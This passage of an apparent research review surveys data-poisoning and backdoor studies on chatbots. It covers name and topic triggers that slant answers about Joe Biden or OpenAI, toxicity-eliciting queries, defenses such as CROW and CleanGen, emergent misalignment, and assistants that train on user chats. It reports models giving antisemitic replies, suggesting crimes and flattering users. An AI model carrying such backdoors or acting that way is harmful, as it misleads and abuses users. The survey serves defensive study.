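Si and colleagues studied which harmless messages draw toxic replies from chatbots that nobody has tampered with. They took posts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board, and from four Reddit forums, and sent them as single messages to two public chatbots. These were a BlenderBot with 90 million parameters and TwitterBot, a model with more than 700 million that its makers had fine-tuned on tweets. The researchers scored each query and reply with Google's Perspective service and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

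The paper gives its results as shares of all exchanges. Dividing them by the share of clean or toxic queries gives these response toxicity rates:

| Source of queries | BlenderBot, clean queries | TwitterBot, clean queries | BlenderBot, toxic queries | TwitterBot, toxic queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, /pol/ | 7.3% | 3.7% | 11.3% | 15.3% |
| Reddit, politics | 1.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 13.1% |
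| Reddit, world news | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 10.9% |
| Reddit, humour | 0.6% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| Reddit, films | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 8.1% |

The Reddit figures are the better evidence that a post's subject affects whether the reply is toxic. Both chatbots gave toxic replies to clean posts about politics about twice as often as to clean posts about films. The /pol/ figures are harder to interpret, because people on that board also write differently. Perspective missed about a third of the sentences that the researchers judged toxic, so some of the "clean" posts from /pol/ were probably hostile.

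Si and colleagues then looked at the clean /pol/ posts that had drawn toxic replies from BlenderBot. Many concerned race, gender or politics, and many were questions. Some were bland. One asked what *The Simpsons* had meant by something, and BlenderBot answered that it was a joke and added an antisemitic remark. But race and politics come up constantly on /pol/, so word counts from these posts alone cannot show that the subjects caused the toxicity. The researchers would have needed to compare these counts with counts from posts that drew civil replies.

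Perspective may also have exaggerated the effect of sensitive subjects. The researchers acknowledge that it is biased against text that mentions marginalised groups. When they checked 950 sentences by hand, they agreed with only 53% of its toxic labels. Perspective could therefore have counted a chatbot's harmless reply about Jewish people as toxic, and such replies are more likely in conversations about politics than about films.

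The researchers trained ToxicBuddy to write new queries, using the clean ones that had drawn toxic replies. In its exchanges with TwitterBot, 23.5% paired a clean query with a toxic reply, compared with 2.7% for the original /pol/ posts. On three chatbots that were not used in its training, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 8.3%, and refinements raised the highest rate to 10.7%. With ordinary small talk, the rate never exceeded 0.71%. The separately built chatbots evidently shared some weaknesses. A safety filter on the replies removed most of the toxicity, but people who had asked a harmless question then got no proper answer.

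All five chatbots are older than ChatGPT, the largest had 2.7 billion parameters, and the tests covered single messages, not conversations, so the rates are weak evidence about today's assistants. But they show why an operator cannot conclude that someone has attacked a chatbot just because it is more toxic about politics than about cooking.

### Words, names and subjects

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) distinguish between syntactic and semantic triggers in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. A syntactic trigger consists of particular tokens, such as the single words in the Virginia Tech experiment, while a semantic trigger depends on the meaning of the message, whatever its wording. For example, a parent who asks whether a baby should have "the MMR jab" would set off a backdoor triggered by the subject of vaccination, but not one triggered by the word "vaccine".

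A person's name has features of both a token trigger and a topic trigger. It is a fixed string of tokens, but people asking about a politician nearly always type the name, so a backdoor tied to it reaches almost everyone interested in the politician. The backdoor can also misfire when a text mentions the politician only in passing.

A semantic trigger works without the user's cooperation and without the attacker returning later. It also looks more natural in the training data than a recurring rare word, because a thousand conversations about an election would not seem unusual.

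A popular subject, however, has the same drawback as a common word for the attacker, because clean training data probably contains many ordinary answers about it. An experiment on questions about Joe Biden, described below, measured how much these answers weaken a backdoor.

### A name that changes a model's judgement

A product name served as a trigger as early as 2020, when *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* poisoned a language model to continue the phrase "Apple iPhone" with negative text. None of the 150 poisoned examples contained the phrase, so an operator could not have found them by searching the training data for it. Human judges rated nearly 20% of the generated texts as negative.

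*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to models that follow instructions. Developers make these models by fine-tuning a language model on many tasks, each with a written instruction and a correct answer. They often gather the examples from public collections that anyone can contribute to. The researchers asked whether planting a few bad examples in some tasks would affect how the model handled a name in other tasks.

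The researchers trained models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on ten datasets, five for judging whether a text is favourable and five for detecting toxic language. Each dataset supplied about 500 examples. The trigger was "James Bond", a stand-in for any name. In the main version of the attack, the poisoned examples were hostile texts that mentioned Bond and were labelled favourable or non-toxic. They then tested the models on 13 other tasks, using hostile texts with Bond's name inserted.

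With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters gave the wrong label to 92.8% of these texts. It performed as well as before on texts without the name. When the researchers reversed the attack, so that the name made the model label texts as negative, 81% of the labels were wrong. The attack still worked 55.6% of the time when every poisoned example had a correct label, so a reviewer who checked every label would have found no errors.

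The hundred examples made up roughly 2% of the training set, which had only about 5,000 in total. Wan and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to poison this way. The model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many errors as the smallest one.

In another experiment, they poisoned a wider range of tasks so that the trigger would disrupt any request. An unpoisoned model wrote about 27 characters on average, but the poisoned one often stopped after one or two. A user who asked for a summary of an article about the named person would get a useless but not insulting answer.

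Wan and colleagues measured wrong labels and broken output, and none of their models produced abuse. The wrong labels could still matter for toxicity, because chatbots often rely on a classifier to block abusive replies. In the paper's example, a poisoned model labels a text that threatens people who like Bond films as containing no threat. If an operator used such a model as a safety filter, it could miss abuse that mentioned the chosen person while still catching other abuse.

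### Slanted answers about Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made the subject itself the trigger and changed what the model wrote about it. The attacker chooses a set of questions $X_t$, such as all questions about Joe Biden, and an instruction *p*, such as to describe him negatively. The poisoned model *M* should then treat a user's question *x* as follows:

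$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \text{ with } p \text{ added,} & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers call the instruction *p* a virtual prompt because the user never sees it and nobody adds it to the user's question. The training data does not contain *p* either. The researchers had a stronger model answer questions under *p*, then paired its answers with the plain questions. From enough of these pairs, the model being trained learns to answer as though *p* were there.

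The researchers attacked Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. They replaced 520 of these examples, or 1%, with poisoned ones, and trained separate models for negative and positive slant. They then asked 200 new questions about each subject, and ChatGPT rated each answer as positive, neutral or negative towards the subject.

| Subject | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, poisoned model | Positive answers, clean model | Positive answers, poisoned model |
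|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 82% | 97% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 35.5% | 73% |

Far fewer examples were enough for a clear effect. Negative answers about Biden rose to 26% with 26 poisoned examples and to 40% with 52. Using more than 520 did not strengthen the attack, partly because some questions, such as who Biden served under as vice president, call only for a name and leave little room for slant.

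So few poisoned examples were enough partly because only seven examples in Alpaca's original data mentioned Biden. Fifty-two poisoned examples outnumbered these clean ones by more than seven to one, even though they made up just 0.1% of the training data. When Yan and colleagues used about 260 poisoned examples and added the same number of clean ones about Biden, negative answers fell from 44.5% to 21.5%. With twice as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 13% of answers were still negative.

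Clean examples on the same subject weaken a backdoor but do not eliminate it. This suggests that the easiest targets may be people and organisations that rarely appear in the training data. Few users would ask about them, so an attacker would have to choose between an easy target and a large audience.

Abortion was the hardest subject to slant negatively. Yan and colleagues suspect that the model had already been trained on so much text about it that new examples could hardly change its tone. The poisoned examples on abortion were also probably milder from the start, which may be another reason. When openly instructed to be negative, the stronger model that wrote them was negative in only 34% of its test answers about abortion, compared with 76.5% of those about OpenAI. Poisoned Alpaca came close to the stronger model's figure on all three subjects, which suggests that it had learned most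 of what it could from the examples.

### How precise and how visible the slant was

The attack hardly affected related subjects. When it targeted Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5% (three answers in 200), and those about Donald Trump rose from 35.5% to 36%. The largest spillover occurred when the attack targeted OpenAI, and negative answers about its competitor DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%.

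The example questions in the paper all name Biden, so a model that had learned to react only to his name would probably have done almost as well as one that had learned to recognise the subject. Questions that describe him without naming him would distinguish between the two models.

Such an attack would be hard to recognise from outside. The clean model was negative about Trump in more than a third of its answers about him, while the poisoned model was negative about Biden in somewhat under half, so someone who saw only the answers could not tell which politician an attacker had chosen. Yan and colleagues also found that readers could hardly spot the bias without consulting other sources, because the answers sounded convincing. The poisoned model answered general questions about as well as before. GPT-4 rated the quality of its answers lower only on the chosen subject, at 5.3 out of 10 instead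 of 7.3.

Larger models were not more resistant. In versions of Alpaca trained by a method that changes fewer weights, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33% with 7 billion weights to 40.5% with 65 billion. The researchers also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, through the company's fine-tuning service, and 29% of its answers about Biden became negative. That model was much closer than Alpaca to the assistants people used in 2023. This result does not mean that an outsider could change the public version of ChatGPT, because a customer of the fine-tuning service changes only their own copy.

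### Whether positive bias is harder to plant

In February 2026, Das and colleagues returned to the topics of Biden, OpenAI and abortion, but considered a different attacker, one who builds a model, deliberately slants it and offers it for download. This attacker can poison any share of the training data, and the researchers tested shares from 5% to 100%. They used Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model, running the main tests on the 7-billion-parameter version and a smaller set on the 13-billion-parameter version.

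Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored each answer for negativity from 0 to 1. The clean model with 7 billion weights scored 0.13. The most successful attack, a version of virtual prompt injection, raised this to 0.37 on average in its plain form, and to 0.48 when the training answers also included an ordinary reply. Attempts to make the model more positive had almost no effect, with a lowest score of 0.10.

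Das and colleagues conclude that positive bias is harder to plant because the clean model was already positive and because the positive training answers were less like what it would have written. They measured this second difference with perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is for a model. The negative answers about Biden had a perplexity of 5.39 and the positive ones 7.24, which correspond to average probabilities of roughly 19% and 14% per token. Training therefore had to change the model more to make the positive answers likely.

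But the scoring scale may account for much of the result. It measures only negativity, so neutral and very positive answers would both score close to 0. The score started at 0.13, so even a perfect attack could have lowered it by only that much. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly and found a different pattern. On abortion, where the clean model was positive only about a third of the time, poisoning added 37.5 percentage points to the positive answers and 22 to the negative ones. Positive bias seems hard to detect when a model is already favourable, but that does not mean it is hard to plant.

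The same study compared word triggers with subject triggers. In the word-trigger attacks, the question was still about Biden, OpenAI or abortion, but the slant was meant to appear only if the question also contained the chosen word. The table shows average negativity after the plain attacks, then after each of two defences.

| Trigger and training method | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
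|---|---|---|---|
| Words (CBA) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Words (EmbedX) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Subject, answers written by GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Subject, answers written by Llama 2 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Subject, slanted answers preferred to normal ones | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Das and colleagues report that subjects generally worked better than words as triggers for negative bias. Most of that advantage came from the attack whose training answers GPT-4 wrote. With answers from Llama 2, a subject trigger did no better on average than a word, and the subject trigger had almost no effect until the researchers poisoned every training example. The quality of the poisoned text may therefore matter as much as the kind of trigger.

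The scores also cover only the three poisoned subjects. A model trained only on slanted answers might have become more negative about other subjects too, and then the poisoned subject would not really be a trigger. Yan and colleagues checked for this with their neighbouring subjects.

### Which defences worked against slant

Of the two defences in the table, CROW trains the suspect model further so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from one layer to the next, on the theory that triggers cause irregular jumps. CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and compares its token probabilities with a second model's as it generates text. It replaces any token to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than the second model does.

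CROW removed some of the weaker backdoors but had no effect, on average, on the strongest. It also did lasting damage to the models. The clean model answered 46% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score 25%. After CROW, the models trained to be negative averaged between 29% and 40%.

CleanGen reduced negativity under all the attacks to about the clean model's level and left the test scores intact. Its main drawback is that the operator has to run two models at once. The test conditions were also close to ideal, because the second model was the clean Llama 2 from which the researchers had made the poisoned versions. Someone who downloads a suspicious model and has that clean copy could use the copy instead. An operator who retrains a chatbot on its conversations could use the previous version as the second model, but CleanGen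 might then also undo harmless things the chatbot had just learned. Das and colleagues did not test this case.

Yan and colleagues tried to remove the poisoned examples before training by having ChatGPT rate the quality of every example and keeping only the best-rated ones, about 9,200 out of 52,000. This left roughly 14 of the 520 negative examples about Biden, and the poisoned model became about as favourable to him as a clean one. The filter was much less effective against flattery. Positive examples about Biden rose from 1% of the data to 1.14% after filtering, presumably because flattering answers look like good ones. Abusive replies should be easier to filter out than either kind, since few raters would rate an insult highly.

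The researchers also followed each question with a request for an accurate and unbiased answer. This had almost no effect on the slant in Alpaca. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cut the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

Wan and colleagues removed the training examples that their model fit worst after two passes through the data. Discarding 6.3% of the training set this way removed half of the poisoned examples and cut wrong labels from 92.8% to 35.2%. The method worked far less well after six passes, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples well enough for most of them to look normal. Catching half of them at that stage would have meant discarding more than half of the training set.

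### Slant, bias and abuse

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to analyse a politician's health plan. A reply that dwells on the plan's faults has negative sentiment, which may be fair if the plan is bad. The reply is biased if the chatbot treats this politician more harshly than it would treat others with a similar plan, which one answer cannot establish. A reply that calls the student an idiot for asking is toxic, whatever it says about the plan. A toxicity classifier would probably not flag the negative or biased replies, so an attack like the one on Alpaca could succeed completely and leave the response toxicity rate at zero.

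The studies differ both in which of these they measured and in what their attackers could do:

| Study | What it measured | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Si | Toxic replies to clean and toxic queries | Send messages, like any user. Nobody changed the chatbots. |
| *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* | Negative text about a product | Add text to the training data |
| Wan and colleagues | Wrong labels and broken output | Write complete training examples, including the answers |
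| Yan and colleagues | Negative and positive sentiment | Write complete training examples, as a supplier of data could |
| Das and colleagues | Degree of negativity, which they treat as bias | Control the whole of the training |

Someone who only talks to a chatbot cannot carry out the poisoning attacks in this table unless the service also accepts complete examples from its users.

None of these studies planted abusive replies that a harmless question about a sensitive subject would trigger. Si and colleagues found toxic replies on such subjects, but nobody had planted them. The Virginia Tech researchers planted toxic replies, but used single uncommon words as triggers. The attacks on Alpaca and Llama 2 used subjects as triggers, but produced slanted replies rather than abusive ones. Grok's antisemitic reply to a harmless question in 2025 is not an example either, if xAI is right that the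 cause lay outside the model.

Poisoning could probably teach a chatbot to insult users when a particular subject comes up, at least if the chatbot is small, like DD-BART. If one model can learn to be negative about a politician, and another can learn to insult anyone who uses a certain word, nothing in the training formula rules out insults tied to a subject. But results on slant probably overstate how easily this would work in a model trained to be polite, because a mildly critical answer about a politician is closer to what such a model already writes than an insult to the user is. A simple first check, suggested by Das and colleagues' perplexity measurements, would be to compare the probabilities a model assigns to slanted and abusive answers before any poisoning.

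A chatbot that learns from the public might also pick up such a trigger without an attacker. If hostile messages cluster around a few subjects, such as the divisive politics that many of BlenderBot 3's visitors wanted to discuss, training on users' replies would associate those subjects with hostility, as a deliberate backdoor does. Polite questions about immigration or religion would then get more abusive replies than questions about gardening, and a test set of small talk would not reveal the difference. An operator could check for this by measuring the toxicity rate for each subject before and after retraining.

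## Safety-trained language models fine-tuned on poisoned conversations

Meta trained LLaMA-2-Chat to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful replies. Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on a dataset in which 30% of the responses were offensive. It then gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic queries, more than twice the rate of BART, a model one-fiftieth the size with no such safety training. Its rate of toxic replies to clean queries stayed near zero. Research on a related effect, emergent misalignment, has found that safety-trained models can also learn to give harmful answers to innocent questions.

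### What LLaMA-2-Chat picked up

The researchers fine-tuned BART, BlenderBot and LLaMA-2-Chat on each of two poisoned training sets. One had 40,000 pairs, of which 12,000 were offensive. The other had 22,000, including 2,200 "specialised" pairs, which were harmful only in context. The share of specialised pairs was lower because fewer were available. The researchers trained each model three times and tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 toxic contexts. The table gives the response toxicity rate for the toxic contexts, before any defence.

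| Test and training data | BlenderBot | BART | LLaMA-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive test, clean training data | 4.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Offensive test, 30% offensive pairs | 14.2% | 22.8% | 50.8% |
| Specialised test, clean training data | 13.1% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Specialised test, 10% specialised pairs | 69.9% | 79.8% | 59.6% |

LLaMA-2-Chat learned the most from the offensive pairs and the least from the specialised ones, so the results don't support a simple rule about size or safety training. BART also went through the offensive dataset ten times, while LLaMA-2-Chat went through it only three times and trained only a small set of added weights. A larger model may simply be better at imitating its training data. The researchers would have had to poison a LLaMA-2 model without safety training as well to isolate the effect of that training.

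Even when fine-tuned on clean data, LLaMA-2-Chat gave toxic replies to 8.8% of the contexts in the offensive test. Cheruvu and colleagues attribute this to toxicity already present in the original model. But the fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's safety training, since small talk contains few refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Running the same test on LLaMA-2-Chat before any fine-tuning would show which explanation is right.

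### Harm that depends on the context

The specialised pairs were of three kinds:

- **Agreeing with a toxic statement.** A user writes that everyone of a certain religion is a liar, and the chatbot says it has noticed that too.
- **Biased opinions.** A user asks who makes a good engineer, and the chatbot answers that women rarely do.
- **Ignoring signs of distress.** A user writes that they haven't slept for days and no longer see the point of anything, and the chatbot cheerfully recommends a party.

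The researchers count all the contexts in this test as toxic, but a message from someone in distress and a neutral question about engineers (both invented examples) contain no abuse. Both are clean queries by the definitions used here. The 59.6% therefore probably includes harmful replies to people who had said nothing offensive, some of them vulnerable. Cheruvu and colleagues report one combined rate for the attack, so it is unclear how many such replies there were. The near-zero rate on clean contexts covers only small talk from PersonaChat.

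The usual correction for a classifier's errors fails here. On labelled examples, the classifier for specialised harm had a precision of about 86% and a recall of about 60%. Multiplying BART's measured rate of 79.8% by precision and dividing by recall gives a true rate of 115%, which is impossible. The classifier must have had higher recall or lower precision on the chatbots' replies than on the labelled examples. The large rise after poisoning is still convincing, but the exact rates are uncertain.

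### Why small talk stayed civil

BART's toxic response rate on clean queries stayed near zero, whereas the rate for DD-BART, which is built on BART, reached 21.98% in the earlier Virginia Tech experiment. The clean queries came from PersonaChat in both experiments. DD-BART also became toxic on clean queries when Cheruvu and colleagues reran the earlier attack, so the difference is unlikely to come only from the type of model or from chance.

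The likely reason, though neither study tested it, is that the earlier attacker interrupted small talk, while most of the later poisoned responses followed loaded contexts, such as provocations, quarrels and cries for help. In the later study, the context was a reliable clue to which responses were toxic. A model that ignored the context after training on the offensive pairs would have given toxic replies to about 30% of all queries.

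The chatbots could have learned to be rude to anything that reads like Reddit, rather than to toxicity itself. A test on small talk would not have revealed this, because even a harmless Reddit post about mending a bicycle reads quite differently from two paid workers telling each other about their pets. Adding polite Reddit posts to the test would have helped check for it. A more direct experiment would train one copy of a model on insults that follow small talk and another on the same insults in their original contexts, then ask both the same harmless questions.

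### Harmful answers to innocent questions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a safety-trained model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. According to Wang and colleagues, the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and personal finance. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives an example closer to everyday conversation. When a user says they have had enough of their husband, a model trained on bad medical advice suggests stealing from him to gain leverage.

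In these datasets, a harmful response follows an innocent request, much as the first insult followed small talk in the earlier Virginia Tech experiment. But the models learned from bad advice or code, not abuse. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Some of these answers could harm the user and would count as toxic in this report, but few need to be insults. Researchers also choose questions that leave room for a harmful answer, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Misalignment rates therefore do not measure response toxicity, and they probably overstate how often an ordinary user would see a misaligned answer.

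In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in each of three fields. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, thirty times each. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Weights | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
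| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Copies trained on good advice in the same fields gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time, so the content of the advice caused the change, not fine-tuning itself.

### Whether size or safety training protects a model

Larger models do not appear to be safer. The largest model in the table had the highest rate in two fields and tied for the highest in the third. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, went from no misaligned answers to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. The models also differ in maker, earlier training and sometimes harmful data, so the figures cannot show that size itself increases the risk. Wang and colleagues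 describe research that also found the effect in models with only half a billion weights.

Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary GPT-4o with a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made both versions misaligned to a similar degree. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried to build in good behaviour earlier, while the models were still learning from general text. This made the models better behaved at first, but harmful fine-tuning still made them misaligned.

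Safety training helped more when the model learned from its own answers. The OpenAI researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and the version with safety training became less misaligned than the one without it. They suspect that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it has to produce the bad answers itself. If they are right, safety training would do little to protect a chatbot that imitates its users' messages, as in dialogue-based learning. It might better protect one that learns from ratings of its own replies, because that chatbot would seldom produce anything abusive for an attacker to reward.

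### Where the harm spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could partly predict which questions would draw harmful answers before the harmful training began. They ran the original model on the training prompts and on 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena that left room for a harmful answer. For each prompt they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. They then measured how far each test prompt *x* lay from the training data:

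$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h(x), \mu)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for the prompt, μ is the average list for the training prompts, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A small *d* means the model represents the prompt much as it represents the training data.

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with only −0.07 before the harmful training. The −0.73 figure uses the layer of each model with the strongest correlation, which inflates it, but the pattern held across many layers. Format mattered as well as subject, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the share of misaligned answers by about half on average.

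This supports the explanation for the two Virginia Tech results. PersonaChat small talk is probably far from Reddit quarrels, so poison attached to the quarrels had little effect on it. In the earlier experiment, the Virginia Tech researchers attached the poison to small talk itself. But they did not measure these distances, and Li and colleagues studied bad advice and code, not insults.

Wang and colleagues explain the spread differently. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that normally appears with toxic speech by disreputable characters, and they call it a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. On this account, harmful training strengthens a character that the model had already learned to imitate from general text. Li and colleagues object that a model told to play an evil character gives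 harmful answers no matter how far they are from any training data, whereas a model fine-tuned on harmful data does not. Both could be partly right if fine-tuning can tie a character to certain contexts, which would fit the activation evidence and the civil replies to small talk.

### How much harmful data it takes

Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona pattern grew stronger with only 5% bad examples, when the models' answers still looked harmless.

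However, low rates of misalignment on a standard test can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When it was told to format its answers as Python code, that rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the data, the rate under the same instruction was 22.3%. The harmless examples had mostly confined the misalignment to contexts that resembled the insecure-code examples.

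Their other dataset shows how a user could trigger such behaviour by accident. It consisted of recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on data with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The researchers chose fish deliberately, but abuse that happened to cluster around one subject could have the same effect. The result also resembles the near-zero rate in the later Virginia Tech experiment, where the chatbots stayed civil in small talk but turned toxic in contexts like those in the poisoned data.

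Adding more harmless data does not reliably remove this kind of association. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model with 14 billion weights learned to give harmful answers when a trigger was present. However much harmless data the researchers added, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 18.5% and 22.8% with the trigger and at or below 0.5% without it. Training on harmless data afterwards can also seem more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers to their usual questions, but Dubiński and colleagues could still elicit such answers with cues from the insecure code after a model had been trained on 10,000 helpful conversations. A chatbot that seems to recover after a few rounds of clean conversations may therefore still turn harmful in the right context.

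The share of bad data is also a crude measure because some bad examples do more damage than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most damaging examples differ from model to model. Less openly harmful text can do more damage. For Qwen2.5 models, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports 21.7% misaligned answers after bad medical advice but only 6.4% after advice on extreme sports, which was more explicitly harmful. A filter that removes only the most obvious abuse could therefore miss more damaging examples.

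Who wrote the examples may also matter. Vetter and colleagues found that training models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The cause could be the format or the machine-written style. Some of the offensive poison in the later Virginia Tech experiment came from Reddit users, which may be another reason its effect did not spread to small talk. In the earlier experiment, a chatbot's insults also affected responses to clean queries far more than people's tweets did, although the tweets were also at a disadvantage because they did not fit the conversation.

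### When a few hundred documents are enough

Backdoors can need far less poisoned data. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models. Model size made little difference, possibly because larger models train on more clean text but also tend to learn more from each example, and the two effects may partly cancel out.

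Teaching a model to insult people may take more than the 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish. An insult, unlike gibberish, has to be fluent and fit the conversation, and in an assistant the poison also has to overcome training in politeness. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. They also did not put the poisoned models through the safety training that a public assistant would normally receive. In a separate test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

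Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to toxicity injection because it worked against a model's safety training. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. But the users in this test asked for something harmful, so it does not show that the model would abuse someone who asked a harmless question.

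None of these tests shows how many poisoned examples an indiscriminate attack on a safety-trained model would need. Wang and colleagues needed about 1,500 wrong answers on health to produce misalignment without a trigger, but they always used 6,000 examples in total, so they could not separate the effect of the number of wrong answers from the effect of their share. An experiment that held the number of insulting replies to harmless messages at 1,500 while adding clean conversations would show whether the clean conversations on a large service dilute such an attack.

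## Ratings, chat logs and saved memories in today's assistants

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI train their models on consumers' conversations by default, and several also learn from users' ratings. In April 2025, such ratings probably helped make ChatGPT flatter people and feed their anger, although nobody had attacked it. In a laboratory experiment, a few hundred dishonest ratings made a small model favour false claims on multiple-choice tests, but the researchers did not try to teach it to be abusive.

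### Whose conversations go into training

Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) summarises a study of privacy policies that found that six leading American companies feed users' messages back into their models. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings*, identifies the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Jennifer King, who led the study, told him that this data is very valuable, partly because models deteriorate if developers keep retraining them on AI-written text.

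The table combines the companies' own policies with Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, a review from September 2026.

| Assistant | Training on consumers' chats | How to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | A setting, or temporary chats |
| Claude | On unless the user declines | A setting, or incognito chats |
| Gemini | On by default | A setting, or temporary chats |
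| Copilot | On by default for signed-in adults in most countries | A setting |
| Grok | On by default, and covers public posts on X too | A setting |
| Meta AI | On by default | No opt-out in the United States. People in the UK and EU can object through a form. |

In November 2026, Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?* listed the same kinds of settings for ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. Business accounts usually have stronger protection, and OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless the customer agrees. Engadget and Kantrowitz did not check whether companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, train on users' conversations.

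Opting out protects a user's privacy but does not protect the model, because an attacker can leave the setting on. Each honest user who opts out also slightly increases the attacker's share of the data.

A rating can also override the opt-out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on an entire conversation if the user rates a reply in it, even if that user has opted out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a similar exception for the feedback and up to 24 hours of earlier chats. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may store a rated conversation for up to five years and train on it. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an example of what the company's models can learn from.

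### What happens to the data before training

The companies describe how they protect privacy in more detail than how they keep out abuse. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in its training data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes tools that remove or obscure sensitive data. Microsoft's privacy FAQ for Copilot goes further and claims "rigorous content filtering" of the training data, but does not explain what is filtered out.

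Google's human reviewers read some conversations, judge whether the replies were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google then trains its models on these suggestions, which come from a reviewer rather than from a hostile user, as in the Virginia Tech experiments.

The policies do not appear to disclose several things that would affect an attacker's chances:

- how much of the training data comes from users' conversations
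- whether a model ever learns to imitate what users write
- how many conversations or ratings the company accepts from one account
- how the company would detect a coordinated campaign.

Some privacy measures may also make attackers harder to find. Judging raters by their record, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3, requires linking each rating to an account. Anthropic removes the user ID before it uses feedback and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. Either company could still look for suspicious raters before it removes the link, but neither describes doing so.

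### How a rating changes a model

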